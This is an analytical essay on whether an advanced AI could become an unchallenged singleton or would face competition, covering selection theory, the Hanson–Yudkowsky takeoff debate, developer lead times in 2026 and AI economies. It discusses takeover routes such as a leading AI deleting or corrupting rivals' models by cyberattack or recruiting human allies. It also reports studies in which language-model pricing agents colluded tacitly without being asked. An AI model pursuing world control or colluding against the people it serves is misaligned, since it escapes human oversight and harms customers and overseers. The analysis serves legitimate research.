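# Whether advanced AI will face lasting competition from other AIs, human economies and alien civilisations

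## The claim that a single AI would have no competitors

In writing about the long-term future, a singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in the early 2000s, and much of the later debate about advanced artificial intelligence relies on it. In many scenarios, one AI system gains such a large lead that it takes control of the world and keeps it. The reasoning goes that this AI then has no competitors, so no outside force penalises it for pursuing wasteful or strange goals. Those goals could stay fixed for a very long time, a state known as lock-in. A multipolar world, by contrast, has several independent powers, none of which can overrule the others. Each has to keep pace with its rivals, and any goal that slows its growth puts it at risk.

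Bostrom (2004) argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* that because a singleton lacks external competitors, no higher level of selection could begin to penalise its policies. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), a critique, said the belief that a singleton will form is implicit, and often explicit, in discussions of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. It traced the belief partly to recursive self-improvement, the prospect that an AI could repeatedly redesign itself, using each gain in capability to make the next.

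### Bostrom's definition and the singleton hypothesis

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as having a top-level agency with two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The agency could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code so widely shared and well enforced that it coordinates everyone who lives under it. Bostrom allowed for a singleton that contains an enormous variety of agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does, and for a machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise goes almost unnoticed.

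Bostrom added that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach of Earth. But many singletons could exist in the universe at once, provided they were too far apart for any causal contact. Being a singleton therefore depends on an agency's neighbours as well as its own abilities, so an AI that ruled the Earth could lose that status when a rival's probe arrived.

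By this definition, a singleton has no competitor able to threaten it. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of a chapter in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes a singleton as internally coordinated and without opponents. Similarly, a monopolist has no rival sellers by definition, but this doesn't help us decide whether a given company is a monopolist. It remains an open question whether any actual AI would become a singleton and stay one.

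Bostrom defined a singleton separately from his "singleton hypothesis", which is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form one. He called the hypothesis an open question but thought it more likely true than not. He pointed to the long growth in the scale of human organisation, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. Better surveillance and lie detection could make central control easier, and an agency with a decisive lead in AI could stop others from catching up. He also named opposing forces, such as cryptography, which makes central control harder, and resistance from people who think the risks are too high.

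The historical trend is weak support for the claim about AI. It took place on one planet, among powers that could reach one another in months at most, so it has no bearing on colonies many light years apart. The singleton hypothesis is also broader than the claim, because a world republic would confirm it. A person can therefore accept the hypothesis and still doubt that one AI will rule.

For an actual AI to be without competitors, four conditions would have to hold:

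1. There is no rival on Earth. No other AI system, state or human economy can resist the AI or outgrow it.
2. There is no effective competition inside the AI's own domain. Its copies and subordinates, and the people living under it, cannot overturn its rule or gradually displace its goals.
3. The AI does not lose control over distance. Colonies and probes keep to its goals even when a message takes years or millennia to reach them.
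4. There are no alien rivals within reach.

Bostrom recognised most of this. He wrote that a stable singleton would have to regulate its domestic affairs so that no internal challenge could arise, and he regarded enforcing laws over cosmic distances as basically a technical problem. He later went further on aliens in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024), where he considered that powers elsewhere may already have norms that an AI from Earth ought to respect.

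Competition returns if any one of the four conditions fails. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be only about 41%. The chances are linked, however, because a method for keeping copies loyal at home would probably help with distant colonies too. The conditions also matter at very different times. An AI might defeat every rival on Earth within a few years but lose control of its first colony ten thousand years later.

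### Competition and selection

If a condition fails, competition or selection can follow, and either can occur without the other. Agents compete when one agent's gains in resources or influence limit what another can have. Selection is a change in the make-up of a population that happens because some types grow or spread faster than others. The claim about singletons usually conflates the two: if the AI has no competitors, there is no selection, and therefore no pressure on its goals.

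In *The Units of Selection*, the evolutionary biologist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three requirements: individuals must differ (variation), the different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates (differing growth), and offspring must resemble their parents in this respect (inheritance). A population changes as long as all three hold. Lewontin stressed how little the list assumes. It specifies no mechanism of inheritance, and it applies to molecules, cells or whole species as well as to organisms. He cited experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues in which bare RNA molecules evolved in a mixture of raw materials and a copying enzyme. With a certain inhibitor present, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. Whether a difference between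 two types affects selection therefore depends on their surroundings.

Lewontin deliberately left scarcity off his list of conditions for natural selection. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if they divide at different rates, even though neither takes anything from the other.

Corporations are closer to the reverse case, since they compete fiercely but accumulate little change through natural selection. Perry Metzger had predicted that natural selection would never end, because limited resources and competing actors able to pass on their characteristics always bring selection pressure. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, responded in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* by asking how much pressure. Corporations go bankrupt and sometimes spin off new companies, but a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely. If the resemblance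 has faded after four generations, no more than four generations' worth of selection can accumulate. DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million bases per generation, which is why a gene with a 3% advantage can spread steadily over some 768 generations. Most of the complicated features of corporations come from human design.

The distinction helps in assessing a recent objection to the singleton claim. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) argues against a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It argues that an AI that has beaten every rival must still watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants, so the pressure towards greater intelligence never ends. That may well be right, but this pressure is a need that a lone AI would have whatever its goal,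 even if it wanted only paperclips, the stock example of a pointless goal. Selection can act on the goal itself only in a population where carriers of one goal outgrow carriers of another. The objection therefore applies to the AI's goals if its descendants differ and can grow at different rates, but in that case the condition about its own domain is already in doubt.

### The Price equation and a worked example

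The strength of selection is something one can calculate. George Price, a chemist by training who took up evolutionary theory in London, published the standard formula in 1970. In words, following Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, the change in the average value of a trait is the sum of two terms. The selection term is the covariance between the trait and fitness, that is, the extent to which carriers of more of the trait also leave more descendants. The transmission term is the average difference between parents and their offspring, weighted by the parents' fitness. In the notation of Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, with capital letters standing in for averages, the equation is:

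ΔZ = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w Δz) / W

Here z is a type's trait value and w is its fitness, the factor by which it multiplies in one period. Z and W are the population averages of z and w, Δz is the difference in trait value between a type and its descendants, and E is an average over the whole population.

The equation is an identity, so it holds for any population by the definition of its terms. It can't be used to predict anything without growth rates and a rate of copying error. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues likened it to the footballer's remark that the way to win is to score more goals than the other side. Gardner replied that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that.

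Suppose two types of AI system are equally common, and one grows by 10% a year and the other by 12%. Their fitnesses w are 1.10 and 1.12, so average fitness W is 1.11. Let z be 1 for the faster type and 0 for the slower, so that Z is the faster type's share of the total. The covariance of w and z is the average of w times z minus the product of their averages, or 0.56 − 1.11 × 0.5 = 0.005. Dividing by W gives 0.0045. If every copy is faithful, the transmission term is zero, and the faster type's share rises from 50% to 50.45% in the first year.

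A shift of less than half a percentage point is small, but it compounds. The ratio of the faster type to the slower grows by a factor of 1.12/1.10, or about 1.8%, every year. The faster type has three quarters of the total after 61 years, nine tenths after 122, and 99% after about 255. The same calculation works for any unit of time. If these rates applied per week, as they might for software that copies itself, the faster type would reach 99% in about five years.

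After 255 years, the slower type has grown to some 36 billion times its original size but makes up only 1% of the total. Bostrom distinguished two ways a type can be outcompeted. It may lose its resources and die out, or, as here, it may survive in undiminished numbers while its share of the world's wealth keeps falling. He thought the second would still be a disaster if only the type with the falling share had lives of value, because the other would use up resources that could have supported more such lives.

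The result changes substantially when copying is imperfect or growth stops. The table gives the faster type's share in three cases. In the second case, 1% of the faster type's stock turns into the slower type each year, and none of the slower type turns back.

| Year | Faithful copying | 1% turns slow each year | Growth stops after year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50.45% | 49.95% | 50.45% |
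| 50 | 71.1% | 47.9% | 71.1% |
| 100 | 85.8% | 46.5% | 71.1% |
| 255 | 99.0% | 44.7% | 71.1% |

With a 1% error rate, the transmission term slightly outweighs selection from the start, and the faster type's share falls towards 44%. With a 0.1% error rate, the share would rise to about 94%. A rate above roughly 1.8% would drive it towards zero despite the type's faster growth. If descendants took their type at random instead of inheriting it, the two terms would cancel exactly and the share would stay at 50%.

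When both types stop growing and nothing dies, their fitness is equal, the covariance is zero and their shares stop changing. Shares can still change if only the total stops growing. In a population of constant size, if the faster type multiplies by 1.009 a year and the slower by 0.991, the faster type's share rises by the same 0.45 points as before, but every gain by one type is a loss for the other. This is why Yudkowsky insists that limited resources alone do not produce evolution, and that a substantial part of the population has to keep dying and making room.

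His own example was a self-copying molecular-scale machine that makes a copy every 1,000 seconds, competing with a variant that takes 999.99999 seconds. If the two started in equal numbers, the variant would need about 660 million doublings to make up 99% of the population. Copies of a single machine would outnumber the atoms in the visible universe after fewer than 300 doublings, so growth would end long before the difference mattered.

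When an AI copies itself, accurate copying affects selection in two opposite ways. It preserves existing differences between copies, which lets selection act on them at full strength, but it also prevents new differences from appearing, and selection cannot act on identical copies. Bostrom expected error-correcting codes and repeated checks to make random copying errors negligible for digital minds. He was less confident about changes that come from learning, adding new abilities, or combining parts of different minds. Any of these could produce value drift, a change in the goals of an agent or its copies that the original did not choose.

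Even a simple change of this kind can have large effects. Yudkowsky's full list of requirements, which includes high-fidelity inheritance over many rounds of birth and death, applies to building complex new adaptations. A reader commented on his post that a single step could be enough, using the example of a self-copying machine designed to stop at a set point. If a mutation disabled the stop mechanism in one machine and its descendants, they would keep multiplying after all the others had stopped.

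## Whether one AI could leave all rivals behind

An AI with no competitors must first have no rival on Earth that could resist it. In a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology or resources large enough to dominate all rivals. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) summarises the chapter for a reading group. A project gains this advantage if its capability gets far enough ahead of other projects, and a faster takeoff (the period of rapid improvement) widens the gap. In the historical races Bostrom looked at, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead. Whether a few months would be enough depends mostly on how fast capability is growing at the time.

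### How a lead in time becomes a lead in power

If a follower repeats the leader's path L months later, and capability doubles every D months, the leader is always L/D doublings ahead, a factor of 2^(L/D). A three-month lead is then a factor of about 1.4 if capability doubles every six months, 8 if it doubles every month, and about 8,000 if it doubles every week.

This assumes that D stays constant, which it may not do if AI systems design their own successors. A simple equation covers the alternatives:

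dS/dt = S^(1+a)

Here S is capability, and a measures whether further improvement gets easier or harder as capability rises. The time to the next doubling is proportional to S^(−a). If a is zero, every doubling takes equally long, and the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays constant. If a is negative, each doubling takes longer than the last, so a delay of L months covers a shrinking fraction of a doubling and the ratio falls towards 1. If a is positive, doublings get shorter, so more of them fit into the delay and the ratio grows without bound.

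The table shows how many times more capable the leader is than a follower three months behind. Time is scaled so that all three cases start at the same growth rate, equivalent to doubling every six months.

| Months since the leader started | a = −1/2 | a = 0 | a = +1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 12 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 2.45 |
| 17 | 1.20 | 1.41 | 112 |
| 60 | 1.08 | 1.41 | equation has broken down |

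In the last column, capability would become infinite after 17.3 months, so the equation must fail before then as hardware or energy runs short. If growth stops at some ceiling, the follower reaches it three months after the leader. The leader may have an enormous advantage in the meantime, but only temporarily, unless it uses those months to stop the follower.

The calculation also leaves out how the two developers affect each other. A follower reads the leader's publications, hires its staff, buys from the same chip suppliers and may steal its work, all of which shorten the delay. Rivals can also resist by sabotaging the leader or persuading a government to seize it, and the leader can sabotage its rivals.

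### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects an exchange from late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They disagreed about whether one AI could "foom", or improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world.

The first of Yudkowsky's two arguments was about growth. Human progress has been roughly exponential while our brains have stayed the same, so he expected faster than exponential progress once it improved the researchers themselves. In the terms above, he expected *a* to be positive for a long time, although he declined to fit an equation because he foresaw sudden jumps and bottlenecks. Our ancestors' brains grew fivefold in about five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

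The second part of the argument was that the gains would stay with one AI. In 2008 a programmer could buy data for a new AI system but not ready-made knowledge to plug into it. Two AIs that had learned separately would store their concepts in incompatible forms, and AIs with different designs could make little use of each other's code improvements. An AI would therefore find it much easier to improve itself than to sell its improvements, so the returns would compound within that AI.

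Hanson thought the growth rate wildly implausible. He estimated that an AI going from unimportance to world domination in a week would need about sixty doublings. At that rate, one every 2.8 hours, a rival one day behind would trail by a factor of about 380. Yudkowsky answered that a week was too short for the whole process, and that a foom lasting two years would serve his argument just as well. The formula supports him if we accept the sixty doublings. Spread over two years, they would occur every 12 days, and an AI with a three-month lead would still be ahead by a factor of about 180. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping such a project secure for two years would be difficult but not unheard of.

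Hanson's own example was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a long head start on some of the century's most valuable ideas and planned to use them to improve its own work, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a big community of builders and users.

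Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. Leads grow when earlier wins help secure later ones and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They shrink when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when firms buy inputs from one another, because a supplier gains from the winner's success. Hanson thinks the first life on Earth left no trace of any other kind because nothing leaked to its rivals, while farming and industry spread to many peoples because information leaked between them.

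Later developments count against Yudkowsky's argument about incompatible designs. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and build on, are very close to the ready-made knowledge that he could not find for sale. But he was right to doubt that AI would arrive as many narrow specialists, each at human level in its own field, because today's leading systems are general. Neither result settles how fast an AI could improve itself, which was the main point in dispute.

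### Whether the leader must outproduce everyone else

In a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's summary, AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. A small group with better technology usually does research more slowly than the rest of the world, so the world overtakes it. He considered a jump that large conceivable but unlikely.

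A factor of 10,000 is a little over 13 doublings, so a team with a three-month lead would need its productivity to double about once a week. A developer with a larger budget would need a smaller gain. One spending $100 billion would need a hundredfold gain, which it could achieve in three months if its productivity doubled every two weeks. One commenter objected that even this was more than necessary, since a project able to overpower the world's main armies would not need to outproduce the whole world economy. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let the firm seize theirs.

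In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's forecast of growth like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that a single project would be able to take over the world at 30% or more. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent of a 30-year lead is between about four months and three years.

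Comparing an AI developer's lead to a great power's 30-year lead overstates the developer's advantage. A great power 30 years ahead would have had 30 years' worth of extra factories and ships, but an AI developer's lead consists mainly of better software and designs. The comparison holds only if AI speeds up the building of physical things as much as it speeds up research.

Kokotajlo's more useful contribution was a simple model in which each project uses its own secret innovations plus everything that anyone has published. Suppose nine rivals each make 100 innovations a year and publish half, while a leader makes 120 and publishes half. The leader can then use 570 innovations and each rival 560. If the leader stops publishing, it still has 570, but each rival has 500. The leader is then 14% ahead of every rival, although it produces less than an eighth of the world's innovations. The gap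 would grow faster if innovations made further innovation easier.

Secrecy therefore matters more in this model than slightly faster research. Kokotajlo expected leading companies to "go quiet" and live on money from investors or governments for several years. He also expected leaks and spying to continue at a human pace even as research accelerated. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. On the other hand, Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs carried it abroad.

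The nuclear case also shows that a state may hold a large lead without using it to conquer the world. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to turn such a lead into a singleton. In the discussion of his chapter, one reader linked this to attitudes to risk. A government would probably refuse a gamble with equal chances of world hegemony and destruction, but an AI that cared only about the very long-term future might accept it.

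Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, examined the same question in a January 2026 essay that contrasts "AI monotheism", the rule of a singleton, with "AI polytheism", a multipolar world of many AIs. He argued that a leader can run away from its rivals only if its doubling time is much shorter than its lead. If training a successor takes three to six months, which he said is common, a leader in a close race completes very few rounds of self-improvement before its rivals begin their own. He also read the available evidence as pointing weakly to a negative value of *a*. Developers must double the resources that go into training for each equal reduction in a model's error, and the supply of chips and electricity grows over months and years. He allowed that an AI able to learn new skills without retraining could improve much faster.

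Even a leader far ahead in intelligence would have to turn that lead into power before its rivals caught up. Winning elections takes years, and Millidge thought cornering the market for chips or staff would probably take more than a few months. He considered a cyberattack the quickest route. The leader could delete its rivals' models or quietly corrupt their training, but only if it could break into computers that other advanced AIs were helping to defend.

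If no such attack succeeds, the leader might still compound its advantage until it outweighs everyone else. Millidge countered that the strongest player in multiplayer strategy games rarely wins this way, because the weaker players see it coming and join forces. The game often settles into two alliances of nearly equal strength. Kokotajlo was more doubtful about coalitions, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face and is harder to pool than trade. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a single project with a decisive advantage.

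Rivals may not unite against a leading AI, because a coalition works only if its potential members fear the leader more than they fear one another. Commenters on KatjaGrace's post cited Cortés and Pizarro, who overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires after arriving with a few hundred men each. Others pointed out that European diseases helped, and that local rebels joined the Spaniards in large numbers. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would recruit allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a human war on strategy.

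Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* concedes that a single AI might get to the top, but argues that it would then break up. Its parts would have conflicting practical interests even if they shared ultimate values, and with no outside enemy they would have little reason to cooperate. The essay holds that outside resistance unifies minds and states, which implies that an AI still fighting its rivals would hold together. So it gives no reason to think that an AI would lose the race on Earth, only that its victory might not last.

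### Gaps between developers in late 2026

The best-measured gap is the one between open-weight models and closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, the researcher Sebastian Raschka counts the days between each major open-weight release and the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well on a fixed index. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Amazon's Ergo 175. The best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, which had matched its score. By 3 December 2026 the lag had grown to 93 days because no stronger open-weight model had been released.

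Other estimates are somewhat longer:

| Source of estimate | Period | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into an index, and compares the average gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports the UK institute's figure, which had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

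Mozilla's estimate is the easiest to convert into a lead in capability. It is based on the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. For closed models that length doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. For open-weight models it doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. Raschka's figures cast doubt on this, because they show the lag rising and falling since 2024 with no steady decline. Mozilla also campaigns for open models. Its comparison uses models running in large data centres, and the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the leader on the index Mozilla used. A rival that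 has the weights but lacks the chips is therefore more than four months behind.

A shorter lag in months does not necessarily mean a smaller lead. In *On Kimi K3* (July 2026), the newsletter writer thezvi estimated that Kimi K3 was probably six months behind, a shorter lag than that of earlier Chinese models, but added that "the months are denser now". The midpoint of the UK institute's range fell about 30%, from 8 months to 5.5. If the doubling time of capability also fell by 30%, the leaders were as far ahead as before.

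These comparisons cover only publicly available models, and developers have stronger ones that they have not released. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 but did not put a model of the same class on general release until June. In a review that month, Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though it found the gain in discovering them unclear. The lead in exploiting flaws is larger than the usual lag between open and closed models.

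Followers also progress faster because of distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. thezvi judged that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to Kimi K3's performance but was far from the full explanation, since Kimi K3 was also by far the largest open model to date. If a leader stopped offering access to its models, as Kokotajlo imagined, followers could no longer distil from them and might fall further behind. The leader would also lose the income from selling access.

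Since 2024, a lead of a few months has not let any developer shut out the rest. This is much weaker evidence about a future period of faster growth. A follower that repeats the leader's path stays L months behind whether a is negative, zero or positive, so a steady lag is compatible with all three cases. The sign to watch for is a doubling time that keeps getting shorter. At Mozilla's figure of 5.5 months, a follower would have to be more than six years behind for the leader to have a 10,000-fold lead. This calculation uses task length as a measure of productivity, though it is only a loose one. If the doubling time fell to a week, today's lag of three or four months would be enough for a lead of that size.

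One close rival is enough to deny a leading developer a decisive strategic advantage, so its lead over its closest rivals matters more than the open-weight lag. Those rivals are other companies with closed models, which Millidge described as seemingly neck and neck. Developers further back can still do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases.

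## Economic competition among AI systems

If no developer pulls far ahead, several advanced AI systems will compete in one economy for computing power, the electricity to run it, paying customers and capital. They will also need bank accounts, licences, contracts and access to other companies' platforms. An AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by choosing its own actions, usually has to get these through a person or a company. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop where an agent called Luna manages $100,000 and two human employees. Andon Labs, the AI testing company behind the experiment, had to sign the shop's three-year lease.

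The competitors may be developers, models, copies of one model, or firms that AI agents run.

| Level | Competes mainly for | What losing means |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Chips, electricity, staff, capital, customers | Bankruptcy or a takeover |
| Models | Users, and a share of the available hardware | The developer withdraws the model |
| Copies of a model | Tasks and running time | The owner stops the copy |
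| Firms run by AI agents | Customers, capital, accounts on platforms | The firm closes |

Competition at one level of the economy doesn't require competition at another. For example, two shops that run on the same AI model can compete for every customer while the model's developer collects fees from both.

AI systems also compete with people, and how much depends on how separate their economy is from the human one. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call an economy of agents permeable if it is open to the human economy and impermeable if it is closed off. They think that on the present course a vast and highly permeable agent economy will emerge without anyone designing it. AI systems would then compete with human firms for customers and capital.

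### Copies that serve different owners

Copies of one model compete whenever their owners want the same money or goods. In December 2025 Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude agents trade the employees' belongings. According to Mint's *Anthropic secretly created a Claude-powered marketplace*, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and no human approved any of them. A seller's agent could get a better price only at the buyer's expense, even though both agents were Claude models. One agent in Anthropic's *Project Deal* welcomed a sale to "a fellow Claude". If such sentiments made an agent too generous, its owner would have a reason to switch models.

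When one copy of a model beats another, the model's market share stays the same, so the competitive pressure on a model comes from owners choosing between models. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) had Claude agents trade books for employees in six offices, then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected the bargaining more than the instructions did. An owner whose agent is competing with other copies of the same model therefore has a reason to switch models to get better deals, which leads to competition between models.

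Owners will switch to a better agent only if they can tell that it is better. Two of the four parallel runs in Project Deal included both Claude Opus 4.5 agents and agents using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The Opus agents completed more deals on average and got better prices, but the people whom Haiku represented didn't seem to notice that they had done worse.

### Free copying and incomes near running cost

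In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) worked out what would happen to an economy whose workers could copy themselves. The workers are uploads, human minds copied into computers, but the argument applies to any trained worker that an owner can duplicate and run on rented hardware.

Hanson gives the example of an uploaded contract lawyer. If a copy of her would earn more than it costs to run, someone makes the copy, which could even start out in debt for its own hardware and repay the loan. Each new copy lowers the going rate slightly, and copying continues until the last copy earns just enough to cover its running cost, plus whatever minimum an upload insists on. This requires only a few willing uploads, because one of them could fill much of the profession with her own copies. Lawyers who refused to copy themselves would have to accept the same low rate or leave.

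To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose customers spend a total of $100,000 an hour on contract law regardless of price, and each copy of an AI costs $1 an hour to run.

| Copies at work | Income per copy per hour | Total profit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100 | $99,000 |
| 10,000 | $10 | $90,000 |
| 50,000 | $2 | $50,000 |
| 100,000 | $1 | $0 |

If anyone may copy an AI lawyer, the number of copies rises to 100,000. Customers get a hundred times as much legal work as 1,000 lawyers could do, for the same money, and nobody makes a profit. A single owner who controlled all copying would rather stop at 1,000.

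The example assumes an unlimited supply of hardware at $1 an hour. If a shortage of chips or power limits the number of copies to 10,000, each can earn $10 an hour, and rival AI owners will bid up the rent on hardware until it approaches $10. The copies are no better off, because the last one still earns no more than its running cost, and the increase in rent goes to the owners of the chips.

In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson said the wage for each type of job would be the sum of the hardware cost, the training cost divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra payoff is needed to keep two productive workers competing for that type of job. With many copies, the training cost per copy becomes tiny.

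Faster economic growth would not keep incomes up for long either. Bostrom estimated that an upload population could double in days or less, so a welfare programme that guaranteed every copy a minimum income would soon go bankrupt unless someone limited copying. Settling space would help only for a while. A civilisation that expands in all directions at the speed of light for t years reaches a sphere whose volume grows as t³, while copies that double at a steady rate grow exponentially. If they double every year, then between year 10 and year 100 the volume grows a thousandfold while the number of copies would grow by a factor of about 10²⁷. If they double only once a century, the same mismatch arises between year 1,000 and year 10,000. Copying must therefore slow to the pace at which new resources come in. From then on, a lineage of copies can grow faster than the available resources only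 at the expense of others.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom described two futures in which free copying and competition produce a rich and complex society that has lost most of what people value. He argued that we have no strong reason to expect evolution to favour the things we care about, but he did not predict either future.

In the first scenario, the "mindless outsourcers", technicians learn to separate uploaded minds into modules for tasks such as arithmetic, language and decision-making. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more. Uploads that buy arithmetic from a specialist outcompete those that do their own. In time, uploads outsource even decisions about their own lives. There may then be no conscious beings left to benefit from the remaining wealth.

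This scenario assumes that modules from different minds would work well together and that the most efficient combinations would be very unlike a human mind. Bostrom accepted that both assumptions might be false, since a mathematics module might work only with a language module made to fit it. Today's leading AI systems are weak evidence against the scenario, because a single general model handles arithmetic, language and planning. The scenario also assumes that these combinations would lack consciousness, which has little to do with their efficiency.

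In Bostrom's "all work and no fun" scenario, the workers stay conscious but give up humour, love, games, art and friendship. These activities were useful to our ancestors, but Bostrom saw no guarantee that they would remain so. Endless repetitive work might earn more and so pay for more copies. The economist Bryan Caplan gave a reason to take this seriously in a 2016 Econlib reply to Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. Hanson expected uploads to behave much as humans do, but employers would choose whom to copy, and Caplan thought they would pick humble workaholics with little personal life.

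Bostrom doubted that play would survive as a signal of ability, like a peacock's tail. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need in order to reproduce. An upload could also prove its abilities by letting an auditor inspect its mind, which would take fewer resources than writing poetry. And some displays are worthless in themselves, such as the Kwakiutl potlatch ceremonies in which rival chiefs destroyed large amounts of their own wealth.

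Both scenarios are most severe when workers' incomes are close to their running costs, because a worker with money to spare can keep a hobby and survive. Their severity therefore depends on how far competition would drive incomes down, and several forces work against this.

### Economies of scale and concentration

Training a model is expensive but copying it costs almost nothing, which may reduce the number of rivals. In the contract-law example, a sole supplier with 1,000 copies makes $99,000 an hour, or about $870 million a year, and could recover a $500 million training bill in seven months. If a second developer trains an equally good model and the two cut prices until each copy earns $1 an hour, neither recovers any of its training cost. A developer that foresees this price war may never enter the market, which is why Hanson's formula includes an extra payoff to keep two workers in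 competition.

Hanson also expected some families of copies to control prices by deciding centrally how many copies to make. Other families might control prices informally, and some might fight among themselves. The developer of a closed model already has central control because customers cannot copy the model.

Open-weight models limit what AI developers can charge. Anyone with suitable hardware can run one without contributing to the cost of training it, so the price of any work it can do should fall towards the cost of the hardware. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a developer can charge a premium for a given level of ability only briefly. To keep charging a premium, it has to keep paying for new models, which favours developers with the most capital.

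### Collusion between pricing agents

Sellers can also avoid competing on price without any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. Each keeps its price high because it expects a cut to provoke cuts by the others. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do this without being asked. They had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival sellers and told each to maximise its long-run profit. In every period, each agent received both sellers' past prices, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from earlier periods. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and neither was told that its rival was a computer.

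The researchers ran the market 21 times for 300 periods with each of two prompts. Under both, the agents settled on prices above the competitive level, the level at which neither seller could gain by changing only its own price. The prompt that repeated the importance of profit brought total profits close to what a monopolist would earn. Prices were lower with the prompt that mentioned that undercutting a rival usually sells more. To find out why, the researchers rewound the market and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

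These sellers were all copies of one model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) used a similar market with four sellers and four cheap models, one each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, each in 20 runs of 200 periods. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. At the monopoly price, each seller made a profit of 0.20 per period, but a seller could raise its profit to 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50 while the others kept theirs unchanged.

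Despite that temptation, four Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit available from full collusion, four Gemini sellers 72%, and four DeepSeek sellers 24%. Four GPT sellers captured none, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. A shared model therefore does not guarantee successful collusion. Mixing models does not prevent it either, since the mixed markets as a group were not significantly less collusive than the single-model ones, although the market with one seller on each model was.

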